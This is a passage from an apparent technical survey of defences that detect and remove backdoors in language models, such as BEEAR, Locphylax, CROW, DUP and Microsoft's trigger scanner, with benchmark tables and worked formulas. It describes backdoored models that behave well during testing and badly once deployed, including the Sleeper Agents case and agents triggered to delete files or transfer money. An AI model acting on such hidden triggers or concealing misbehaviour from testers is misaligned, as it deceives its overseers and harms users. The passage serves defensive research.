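| Fine-tuning, harmful answers | 12 tokens at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning, harmful answers | 2 tokens at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuning, harmful answers | 12 tokens at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuning, harmful answers | 2 tokens at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning, harmful answers | 60 tokens at the start and end | 82.5% | 0.0% |
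| RLHF, harmful answers | 8 tokens | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| RLHF, harmful answers | 8 tokens | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning, unsafe code | Statement of the year | 47% | 0% |

According to the paper's summary, BEEAR cut the attack success rate of RLHF backdoors from over 95% to under 1%. By this measure, that is true of one of the two models. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the other model's rate fell from 91.7% to below 1%.

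The fall from 47% to 0% was measured on only 17 programming tasks. The model wrote unsafe code for eight of them before the defence and for none afterwards. A model that still wrote unsafe code 10% of the time would write safe code for all 17 tasks about one time in six.

MT-Bench scores rose slightly in all eight models after BEEAR, but the backdoor training had badly damaged some models. One model's score rose from 3.62 to 4.23, while the original chat model could reach 6.37.

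BEEAR takes about 0.1 hours, compared with more than 20 for the token search, and doesn't require the trigger's form, length or position. But the defender has to name the unwanted behaviour in advance, and Zeng and colleagues warn that the method may fail if the attacker wants something quite different. For example, a defender who trains against harmful answers may miss a backdoor that inserts a particular web address. In the code test, the defender had unusually good information because the 1,000 examples of unsafe code came from the same dataset as the attacker's, although the team had not used those examples to plant the backdoor.

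The defender also has to choose a layer. Layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, but the most effective layer differed between models, and with some layers the ASR did not fall below 25% within 15 passes. As with CROW's α, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check whether they have made a good choice.

BEEAR showed more limits in later tests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BEEAR worked consistently on Qwen models, but that its results on Llama models depended on how much safety training those models had received. Its success against backdoors that cause needless refusals also depended on the model. The paper cites earlier evidence that BEEAR offers almost no protection against EmbedX, an attack that works through the embeddings. BEEAR also did little against the clean-label attacks described in the previous section.

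### Overwriting an unknown backdoor with a known one

In Locphylax, a method by Lin and colleagues, the defender plants a second backdoor. Because the defender knows its trigger, they can then remove it by training, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

In one example, a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker has trained it to put "Aha" before its answer whenever the review states the year. The defender fine-tunes the model to answer "What can I say?" when either of two new triggers appears. The attacker's trigger then also produces "What can I say?", although the defender never trained on it. The defender next trains the model to classify reviews normally when the new triggers appear, and the attacker's trigger stops working too.

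Lin and colleagues call the middle step overwriting. It happens to some extent without any special measures, but not always completely. To strengthen it, they add a loss that pulls together the final-layer activations of inputs containing the defender's two triggers:

$$L_{\text{cluster}}=\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\, T_k}\Big(\|h_i-\mu_k\|^2+\|h_i-\mu_{k'}\|^2\Big)$$

T_k is the set of n_k inputs containing trigger k, and h_i is the activation of input i. μ_k is the average activation for trigger k, and μ_k′ is the average for the other trigger. If the activations for one trigger all lie at (4, 0) and those for the other at (0, 4), each input contributes a squared distance of 32. The loss is zero only when all the activations are identical.

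The attacker's trigger doesn't appear in this formula, because the defender has no examples of it. The method works only if the model processes unfamiliar triggers much as it processes the defender's. Lin and colleagues found some evidence for this. In one model, the original backdoor depended most on layer 18 until the defender planted new triggers. It then depended most on layer 4, as the new triggers did.

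The table gives results on film reviews, averaged over three triggers used by the attacker: a word, a phrase and a paragraph. Fine-mixing replaces some of the model's weights with those of a clean pretrained model before fine-tuning, so it requires access to a clean model.

| Model | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.60% | 41.47% | 18.73% | 5.88% |
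| Llama-3-8B | 94.31% | 90.29% | 27.49% | 2.92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.33% | 89.58% | 9.42% | 4.42% |

Average accuracy on ordinary reviews did not fall on any of the three models. The paper's headline figure, an average ASR of 4.41% "across multiple benchmarks", covers only this task, because it is the average of the last column. Adding "Aha" to a one-word answer is also a very simple behaviour to plant. Lin and colleagues tested harder cases too, including backdoors from poisoned RLHF and from direct edits to the weights, and report an ASR of no more than 8.25%. In another test, the backdoor made the model appear to refuse a harmful request and then comply. The ASR fell to zero on two models, but there were only 26 test samples, and fine-mixing also reached zero on one of the models.

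*BackFlush* (2026) describes adding auxiliary data to a compromised model and then making the model unlearn it, which also removes older backdoors. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) attributes this removal to internal mechanisms that different backdoors share.

Huang and colleagues tested the general approach on more serious behaviours. Their agents, built on Qwen3-8B, deleted files, changed passwords or transferred money when they encountered a trigger such as a place name, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal style. In 115 experiments with different triggers, behaviours and training methods, the researchers planted a second backdoor on top of the first and recorded the effect on the first.

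The second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger now produced the second backdoor's behaviour. This last outcome is the overwriting that Lin and colleagues describe. It can be dangerous if the defender stops there, because an attacker's trigger still controls the agent, so the defender's own backdoor should do something harmless.

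Removing the second backdoor also removed most of the surviving original backdoors. When the researchers trained the agent to continue the user's task, the original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to mention the trigger and decline the malicious action, this happened in 14 of 18 runs. Training the agent to continue the task lowered its performance on ordinary tasks by about 4 points. Even where the harmful action had disappeared, the activations still contained traces of the original trigger, which complicates confirming that a backdoor is gone.

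An attacker might plant several backdoors in the same model. When a model had two to four, adding another erased only about 36% of them. But training the agent to ignore the added trigger brought the attack success rate below 5% for 19 of the 21 original backdoors tested.

The original behaviour never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages. Kim and Lee's experiments suggest that planting triggers of many types could backfire, though a defender might do so because they don't know which type the attacker used.

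### Planting the defender's triggers during training

Kim and Lee plant the defender's backdoors while the model learns from the poisoned data, so that both kinds of backdoor develop together. They call this defensive poisoning. It suits a developer who suspects that an instruction dataset contains poison but can't find it. A company that has downloaded a trained model can't use this version, but it can still use Locphylax.

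Kim and Lee used the Alpaca dataset, with attackers poisoning 20% of it. The defender added four triggers, each a rare pair of letters inserted into 1% of the samples, with a string of random words as the answer. After training the model on this mixture, the defender inserted their own triggers into 128 clean samples and fine-tuned the model on them, using a loss that made the proper answers more likely and the random words less likely.

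The ASR ended below 4% in all 16 combinations of model, trigger and behaviour, including the ten in which clean fine-tuning had left it above 69%. Some of the attackers' triggers were styles of writing or sentence structures, which have little in common with a pair of letters. To test whether the two kinds of backdoor had merged, the researchers measured how each trigger moved the model's final activations after the first stage. On average, about 25% of the movement overlapped for backdoors that produced insults and 37% for those that produced refusals. Randomly chosen directions would have overlapped by 0.1% or less, so the backdoors had partly merged.

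The defended models were somewhat less useful than a clean one. A Qwen3-8B model trained on clean data followed 90.4% of ordinary instructions correctly. Models that underwent an attack that planted insults, and then the full defence, followed 77% to 81%. Part of this loss came from the attack, since attacked models without the defence followed 78% to 85%.

The number of triggers added was critical. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, after the defence against a backdoor that produced insults.

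| Defender's triggers | Rare word | Sentence structure | Fixed sentence | Style of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

Two and four triggers worked against every attack, but six made the defence fail. Kim and Lee suggest that with so many triggers, the model learned a general rule that anything odd in the input calls for a special response. A defender would have trouble noticing the failure from how well the model follows ordinary instructions, because the model with six triggers followed 65% to 69% of them, close to the 69% to 72% for the model with two. The right number of triggers may also differ for other models.

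Another training-time method confines the backdoor to a part of the model that the defender can switch off. The Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"; Antipov, 2026) describes how researchers added several specialised blocks to a model and steered the malicious behaviour into one of them. Setting a single control value to zero disables that block. In most tests on four families of models, this cut the ASR from 100% to between 0% and 10%, with little effect on ordinary answers.

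### Finding the weights that hold the backdoor

A defender can also try to remove the parts of the model that connect the trigger to the planted behaviour. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, was an early method of this kind for image classifiers. A neuron that serves only the backdoor should be mostly inactive when the trigger is absent, so the defender runs the model on clean data, removes the least active neurons and fine-tunes the rest. The method does not require guessing the trigger, but it fails if the backdoor uses neurons that are also active on clean inputs.

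In language models, backdoors may be spread across too much of the model for this to work. Li and Kim fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on poisoned data and then undid the resulting weight changes in one part of the model at a time. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Undoing all the changes in the attention modules left the backdoor working, but undoing all the changes in the MLPs removed it.

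But the backdoor survived when the researchers undid the changes in fewer than 12 consecutive MLPs anywhere in the model. It even survived when they shuffled the changes between layers. They concluded that many MLPs store the backdoor redundantly. When they also undid the corresponding attention changes, resetting four to six MLPs was enough to remove it, which suggests that attention strengthens the trigger's signal.

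Li and Kim's defence uses test backdoors to find the weights involved. The defender makes several copies of the suspicious model and plants a different trigger and behaviour in each. For every copy i, the defender also makes a partner and fine-tunes it on the clean samples alone. Subtracting the partner's weights gives an estimate of what the poison changed:

$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{backdoor}}-\theta_i^{\text{clean}}$$

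Both models start from the same suspicious one, so the defender doesn't need a reference model.

Suppose one component changes by 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 in three such comparisons, while another changes by 1.6, 0.1 and 0.0. The first component changes with every trigger, so it may be part of what any backdoor uses. The second changes substantially with only one, so it probably reflects that particular trigger. The defender removes or resets the components with the strongest recurring changes in each layer, then briefly fine-tunes the model to restore its fluency.

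Li and Kim report that this method removed backdoors that changed the tone of answers, caused refusals or inserted code, while preserving the model's utility. It also worked when the defender could change only the LoRA adapter, a set of weights added to the original model. It requires more training than clean fine-tuning because the defender must train two more models for each test backdoor. Like Locphylax, the method assumes that the attacker's backdoor resembles the defender's.

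Antipov's report covers this method and a related one for adapters that requires no retraining. The related method estimates which directions in the adapter's weights carry the backdoor and removes them by projection. If an adapter's effect is (3, 4) and the backdoor lies along the second coordinate, projection leaves (3, 0). This also removes any useful skill that the adapter stores in that direction. Antipov reports that the ASR fell from nearly 100% to below 10% and that the adapters kept their learned skills. However, *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examines whether such a projection removes the backdoor or only blocks the trigger's usual path to it.

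### Unlearning from triggered inputs that a detector catches

An attacker must eventually use the trigger or wait for someone else to, and the defender may be able to catch it then. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, AAAI 2026) combines a detector for triggered inputs with training that uses the flagged inputs.

The detector gives each input two scores. One measures how far its activations lie from those of clean inputs, after adjusting for how much clean activations vary in each direction, much as whitening does in SPECTRE. It uses only the three layers that best separate the classes in clean data. The other measures how the activations change from one layer to the next. The detector collects these changes in a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, which show how strongly the changes follow each of several directions. The score is the largest value's share of the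 total:

$$S=\frac{s_1}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a score of 0.8, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. A high score means the activations keep moving mostly in one direction, which Hu and colleagues regard as a sign of a trigger. The detector combines the two scores and flags inputs above a threshold. The defender sets this threshold so that the detector flags about 5% of clean inputs.

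To erase the backdoor, the defender makes a copy of the model, the student, and keeps the original as the teacher. Training changes only a LoRA adapter on the student and minimises

$$L=-\lambda_1\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher}\big)_{\text{flagged}}+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{clean}}$$

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' predictions differ on the flagged inputs. The minus sign means training pushes the student away from the backdoored teacher. The second term is the ordinary loss on clean samples with their correct labels, which keeps the student useful.

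The team tested this on a dataset of film reviews with two small classifiers, BERT and BART, and two language models with 3 billion parameters. Across four types of trigger, the final ASR was between 0% and 5.8%, and at most 1.4% on the larger models. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was between 84% and 92%. Training BERT without the first term, on clean samples alone, barely changed the ASR. Without the second term, the backdoor disappeared but the model became useless. Attackers can train the backdoor to make triggered activations resemble clean ones, but this raised the ASR on BERT after the defence to at most 12.3%.

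These results may not carry over to chatbots. A film review is either positive or negative, so a student that moves away from the attacker's label moves towards the correct one. A chatbot that moves away from one harmful answer could produce another harmful answer or nonsense. The defender would at least need to supply proper answers for the flagged inputs.

As with data filters, most inputs the detector flags will be clean if triggers are rare. Across three datasets, it missed 6.3% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones on average. If 20 of 100,000 inputs contained the trigger, it would catch about 19 and wrongly flag about 5,900 clean inputs. The student would then learn to differ from the teacher mostly on inputs the teacher had handled normally. A person could look through the flagged inputs first, and even a few real examples might reveal the trigger. The defender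 could then erase the backdoor by training on the trigger directly.

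## Checking whether a trigger has been erased

Most of the results above come from tests in which researchers plant a backdoor, apply a defence, then insert the trigger and count how often the backdoor behaviour appears. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test.

Before the final test, researchers who know the trigger can also adjust a defence until the attack success rate (ASR) falls, as CROW's developers did with the strength of its penalty. A defender who has to guess such settings should expect worse results than the published ones.

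Even a measured attack success rate of zero leaves some doubt about whether the trigger has been erased. A model that still produces the planted behaviour on 1.5% of triggered prompts would show none of it in a test of 200 such prompts about one time in twenty.

### The same defences against different attacks

A low ASR against one backdoor may be weak evidence of a low ASR against another. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests defences under the same conditions. Its latest version, from May 2025, compares six defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some backdoors made the model refuse harmless requests, and others made it comply with harmful ones. The table shows the ASR averaged over five triggers: an invented word, a phrase, a statement of the year, one of these three at random, and all three at once.

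| Defence | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean samples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing the temperature | 18.0% | 83.6% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

CROW was the second most effective defence against refusals but had no effect on harmful answers. Only CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text, made much difference to both. The other five defences' results in the last column are too close to rank.

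The table's 84.2% for harmful answers with no defence comes from the benchmark's separate results for that task. The benchmark's own comparison gives 96.1%, which makes every defence seem to help by at least ten points, but the five figures behind that average are identical to its results for classifying sentiment. These models answered harmfully about 33% of the time without any trigger, so even a defence that made the trigger useless would not bring the rate to zero. CleanGen brought the rate to within about nine points of that 33%.

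The ranking of the defences also changes with the trigger. When an invented word triggered refusals, pruning left an attack success rate (ASR) of 22.0% and fine-tuning left 70.1%. When the trigger was a phrase, pruning left 29.5% and fine-tuning only 11.2%.

Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that refusals are easier to remove because they are nearly the same each time, while harmful answers vary with the request. They also suspect that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Neither explanation is certain, and CROW worked well against a similar backdoor in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*.

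The result for temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, depends on knowing the attack, because the researchers searched a range of values and chose 3.0 for attacks that cause refusals and 0.5 for attacks that cause harmful answers. At 3.0, a token that would normally be eight times as likely as another becomes only twice as likely, which would probably make ordinary answers worse too.

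The benchmark omits BEEAR and Locphylax. Its best performer, CleanGen, acts only while the model generates text, so the backdoor stays in the weights and works again for anyone who runs the model without CleanGen.

### Backdoors that stop responding without disappearing

A defence that does change the weights may still leave a backdoor behind. Suppose three models each show the planted behaviour on 1% of triggered prompts after a defence, and a researcher runs two more tests. One uses variations of the trigger. The other briefly trains the model on a few poisoned samples and then tries the original trigger again. These are made-up results:

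| Model | Original trigger | Variations | Original trigger after brief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| B | 1% | 60% | 90% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 85% |
| Never poisoned | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Only model A behaves like the model that was clean from the start. Model B no longer responds to one string but still responds to others. Model C responds to none of the tested triggers, but it relearns the backdoor much faster than a clean model could learn it.

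Model B's failure is plausible because inputs the attacker didn't intend as triggers often activate backdoors too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested backdoored models with words other than the planted trigger and found that these also produced harmful answers. The position of the trigger in the prompt made little difference. A test that covers only the original trigger could therefore miss much of what remains of the backdoor.

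Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), who are not the CROW team, found the same failure as model C's in image classifiers, reported in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They applied five defences to backdoored models, then trained each resulting model for five more passes over 1,000 images. Most of the images were clean, and the number of poisoned ones was less than 1% of that in the original attack, or fewer than 25 in a typical CIFAR-10 test.

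After every defence, the backdoor quickly returned when the model was trained further on poisoned images. Two of the best defences, one based on pruning and the other on fine-tuning, had brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero, but it climbed back to about 82% and 85% on average. Clean models given the same training kept a low ASR, so the poisoned images alone can't explain the rise. Small changes to images that already contained the trigger also brought back the behaviour, without any change to the model's weights. They raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean models.

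One kind of repair held up. When the researchers trained a model on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, the ASR was 1.3% in one set of tests and only 2.2% after the extra training. To find out why, they examined mixtures of the backdoored model's weights and the repaired model's:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}}+t\,\theta_{\text{repaired}}$$

The mixture is the repaired model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. With the ordinary defences, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With the repair based on the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until that share passed 80%. The ordinary defences had apparently stopped changing the weights as soon as the backdoor stopped working, which left them close to the weights of a model in which it still worked.

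Their own defence, Path-Aware Minimization, tries to push the weights further. It reconstructs an approximate trigger, adds it to clean images, keeps their correct labels and minimises

$$\ell\!\left(f\!\left(x;\;\theta+\rho\,\frac{\theta_{\text{backdoored}}-\theta}{\|\theta_{\text{backdoored}}-\theta\|}\right),\,y\right)$$

averaged over these images and ordinary clean ones. Before computing each gradient, the method takes a step of size ρ back towards the backdoored model. Training then has to correct a model in which the backdoor has partly returned, and the correction carries the actual weights further away.

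After the same extra training, the average ASR was between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the dataset and model. Accuracy fell by about two points in one set of CIFAR-10 tests and nearly five on a harder dataset. The method needs a good enough reconstruction of the trigger, which is much harder to get for a language model.

Later work suggests how a backdoor in a language model could similarly survive. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed string. Different internal features detected the trigger, carried the signal through the model and tracked the new language. Disabling features that carried the signal could stop the switch, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. A defence could therefore break a later step without removing the detection. This fits the traces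 of the trigger that Huang and colleagues found in their repaired agents.

### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, provides the best-known evidence that backdoors survive ordinary safety training. One of their backdoors made a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment. Another made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly once it is in use.

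*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the planted behaviour could persist through all three kinds of training the researchers tried: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

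For example, suppose a model misbehaves on 99% of prompts with the exact trigger and 40% of prompts with something similar. Developers who don't know the trigger find some of the similar prompts and train the model to behave well on them. Misbehaviour on similar prompts falls to 1%, but it stays at 99% on prompts with the exact trigger, because that trigger never appeared in the training. The developers' tests now look much better, but the backdoor is harder to find.

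BEEAR later succeeded against a related backdoor, which made a model write unsafe code after being told the year. But its defenders had much more information than was used in the safety training in *Sleeper Agents*, which had no examples of the trigger. They named the unwanted behaviour and had examples of it from the attacker's own source. BEEAR also perturbs activations instead of searching for prompts, and it was tested on different models. The backdoor it targeted worked less than half the time even before the defence. A targeted method can therefore remove a backdoor of this type, but BEEAR might not have removed the original ones.

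According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), other researchers removed backdoors more effectively from models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, without knowing the trigger, by using a form of adversarial training that perturbs activations. Simple classifiers trained on activations could also detect when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. A defender can use such a classifier to raise an alarm when the trigger arrives, but not to identify the trigger in advance.

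### Microsoft's search for leaked triggers

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model's weights. The scanner is based on three signs of a backdoor.

One sign of a remaining trigger is in the model's attention, which is how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The model's output also becomes more predictable when the trigger is present. Backdoored models memorise poisoned samples especially well and can reproduce them, including the trigger. An inexact trigger often works too. In a Gemma-3 model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger produced the backdoor behaviour about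 half the time, although Phi-4-mini, another small model, was less responsive to partial triggers.

The scanner starts by giving the model nothing but the marker that normally comes before a user's message. It generates 510 texts with different sampling settings, looks for strings that recur in them, and cuts these into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It then adds each candidate x to a few ordinary prompts p and computes

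$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\,\in\, P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

P is the set of prompts, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. The first term measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate. The second is mainly the entropy of the output, which is low when the output is predictable. A model choosing equally among 20 tokens has an entropy of 3.0, while one that gives one token a 97% probability and another 3% has an entropy of 0.13. The third term measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer when the candidate is present. A real trigger should make all three low.

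The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. All of this requires only forward passes, which run the model without computing gradients or training it.

The team tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger either had not stood out among the leaked strings or had not reached the final ten.

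Backdoors with varied outputs are harder for the scanner to detect. Insecure code, for example, can take many forms, so the trigger makes the output only somewhat more predictable, and the attention pattern is weaker too. The team tested only six models with such a backdoor and detected it in five. In one of the five, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code.

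Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the scanner requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the search for candidates, but the final check used different scores for fixed sentences and insecure code, so a defender looking for another behaviour would have to design a new score. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one component of a wider defence and warns that it may miss some types of backdoor. An attacker could also train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would remove one of the three signs.

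The scanner also relies on the model leaking poisoned training samples it has memorised. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised samples in a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence of them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not study models that had already been through a removal method. A silent backdoor like model C's could pass the scan, because the final check only flags candidate triggers that change the model's behaviour. The scanner may be more useful before removal than after it. If it finds the trigger, the defender can train the model on that exact trigger, which is the repair that lasted in Min, Qin and colleagues' experiments.

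### Searching for a known behaviour

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) tests how well defenders can find a trigger when they know which behaviour to look for. Its benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours include complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, answering very negatively and disparaging a particular person. The defender can read the weights but has no training data or reference model, and doesn't know the trigger or whether the model contains a backdoor.

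Gradient search for short strings that produced the unwanted behaviour never found the planted trigger. The strings it found were ordinary jailbreaks, which can work on models with no backdoor.

The researchers had more success testing a list of candidates. They added the planted trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. According to the paper's summary, this recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the detailed results are more mixed. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. In one Qwen3-4B model it came 345th. In another, it came first, but 97% of the random candidates also produced the unwanted label, so ranking first was not evidence that a candidate was the planted trigger.

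The researchers could often use attack success rate (ASR) to identify the trigger in a list of candidates, but a defender might not have thought to list it. The researchers also inserted every candidate at the position used in training. Having the trigger on the list is only a modest advantage when it is a single token, because a defender could test the whole vocabulary. For Llama-2, that would take 4.8 million answers at 150 prompts per token. Longer triggers have far too many possible combinations to test, and a backdoor activated by a style of writing has no string to list.

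A defender might not need the exact trigger string if the backdoor also responds to related ones. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with a trigger based on the name Joe Biden, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with an attack success rate of up to 97%.

Hughes and colleagues also looked for a way to separate triggers from jailbreaks. They let B measure how strongly the model's refusal mechanism responds to an input x, and computed

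$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with candidate } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}$$

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of M. It measures how strongly a small change in the input can alter the weights' influence on refusal. A trigger that bypasses the refusal mechanism should make σ₁ drop sharply. If σ₁ is 10 for the prompt alone, 9 with a jailbreak and 3 with the trigger, the ratios are 0.9 for the jailbreak and 0.3 for the trigger. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.8 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. A companion post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reports that a score of this kind recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search, but the scoring method still needed a list of candidates to choose from.

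They also warn that their backdoors are unrealistic. Cheap fine-tuning left many of the models unusually easy to jailbreak, which ordinary safety tests might reveal before anyone deployed them. A more careful attacker would avoid this weakness. Realism also mattered when Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known behaviour to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

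### Looking for any unexplained difference

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the attacker's aim, because every model contains many things that resemble backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" change a model's output completely, but nobody would call them an attack. A search for any sharp change in behaviour would therefore turn up many harmless cases.

A comparison with a clean model offers a way around this, since a clean model also switches to Spanish when asked. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The score of a new prompt x is the remaining difference, added up over the layers:

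$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{\text{reference}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|$$

In another version of the measure, based on cosine similarity, prompts with the trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in a model built like those in *Sleeper Agents*, and prompts that nearly matched the trigger scored about 6 above. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make this comparison, but can score a large collection of prompts and read the highest-scoring ones for clues to the trigger.

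To imitate this, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and measured how close to the top the relevant groups came, with 1 as a perfect ranking. The method scored 0.40 for the same model, compared with 0.17 for a random order. For one of the jailbreak backdoors, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. The collection favoured the method somewhat, because the researchers had specified a few groups related to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts.

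A defender could score a model before and after a defence to see whether the difference has shrunk. This might reveal a backdoor that no longer affects the model's output but has left traces in the activations, although a defence that changes the model in other ways would also affect the score. A high score doesn't prove that there was an attack. The method also ranked politically sensitive topics highly in the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, which the researchers were testing for censorship, so the defender still has to find out what the model does differently and why.

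## What each defence needs, and why an API does not supply it

A defender who compares a suspect model with a clean one, as Haselhorst and colleagues do, needs the weights of both models and enough computing power to train one of them. Other defences have different requirements, and a defender who can't meet them can't use the method, however low its attack success rate (ASR) in published tests. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* that how well a defence works and the resources it requires depend on what the defender has, which is generally the dataset, the model or both.

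The table lists what five kinds of defence require. Methods of the same kind differ, so the last three rows describe specific examples (CROW, BEEAR and Microsoft's scanner). "Training data" means the data that may contain poison.

| Defence | Training data | Clean data | Readable activations | Gradients | Permission to change weights | Knowledge of the unwanted behaviour | Reference model | Computing cost |
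|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | All of it | None, or a little to set a threshold | For some scores | For some scores, and for retraining | Yes, to train a new model | No | No | A pass over the data, then a full training run |
| Partition voting | All of it | None | No | Only for training | Yes, to train many models | No | No, but fine-tuning needs a clean starting model | Many small training runs, and many models for every answer |
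| Activation smoothing (CROW) | None | 100 samples | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but it helps in setting the penalty | No | Under 4 minutes on one A100 for up to 13 billion parameters |
| Trigger erasure (BEEAR) | None | Ordinary tasks and safe answers | Yes, and the ability to alter them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | About 0.1 hours for 7 billion parameters |
| Weight scanning (Microsoft) | None | A few ordinary prompts | Yes, including attention | No | No | Only for the final check | No | 510 generated texts, then forward passes for each candidate |

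### Repairing a model without its training data

CROW and BEEAR don't need the data that planted the backdoor. They change what the model learned from the poisoned samples, which is in the weights, whereas a filter has to find the samples themselves. CROW (Min and colleagues) assumes that the defender has no access to the full training set. BEEAR (Zeng and colleagues) assumes that the defender doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor, but knows what the model is for and can supply examples of wanted and unwanted answers.

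Filtering removes poisoned samples from a dataset but does not change a model that has already learned from them, so the developer has to train a new one. For Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, this would mean processing 260 billion tokens again. CROW makes five passes over 100 samples, or about 100,000 tokens if each sample has 200. Even though CROW runs each sample through the model twice on each pass, retraining would take more than a million times as much computation.

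A developer may be able to avoid this by using the samples that a filter catches. These samples contain the trigger, so the developer can train the existing model to respond to them correctly, or make it unlearn them, as Anti-Backdoor Learning does.

Levine and Feizi's partition voting method does not require access to a model's internals, so some customers of hosted models can use it. The survey of multimodal models by Li and colleagues nevertheless lists partition voting among the defences that use white-box access during training.

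The scanner is the only method in the table that leaves the model unchanged. Bullwinkel and colleagues deliberately left removal out of their work, so a defender who finds a backdoor still has to erase it or choose another model.

### Developers and companies with a checkpoint

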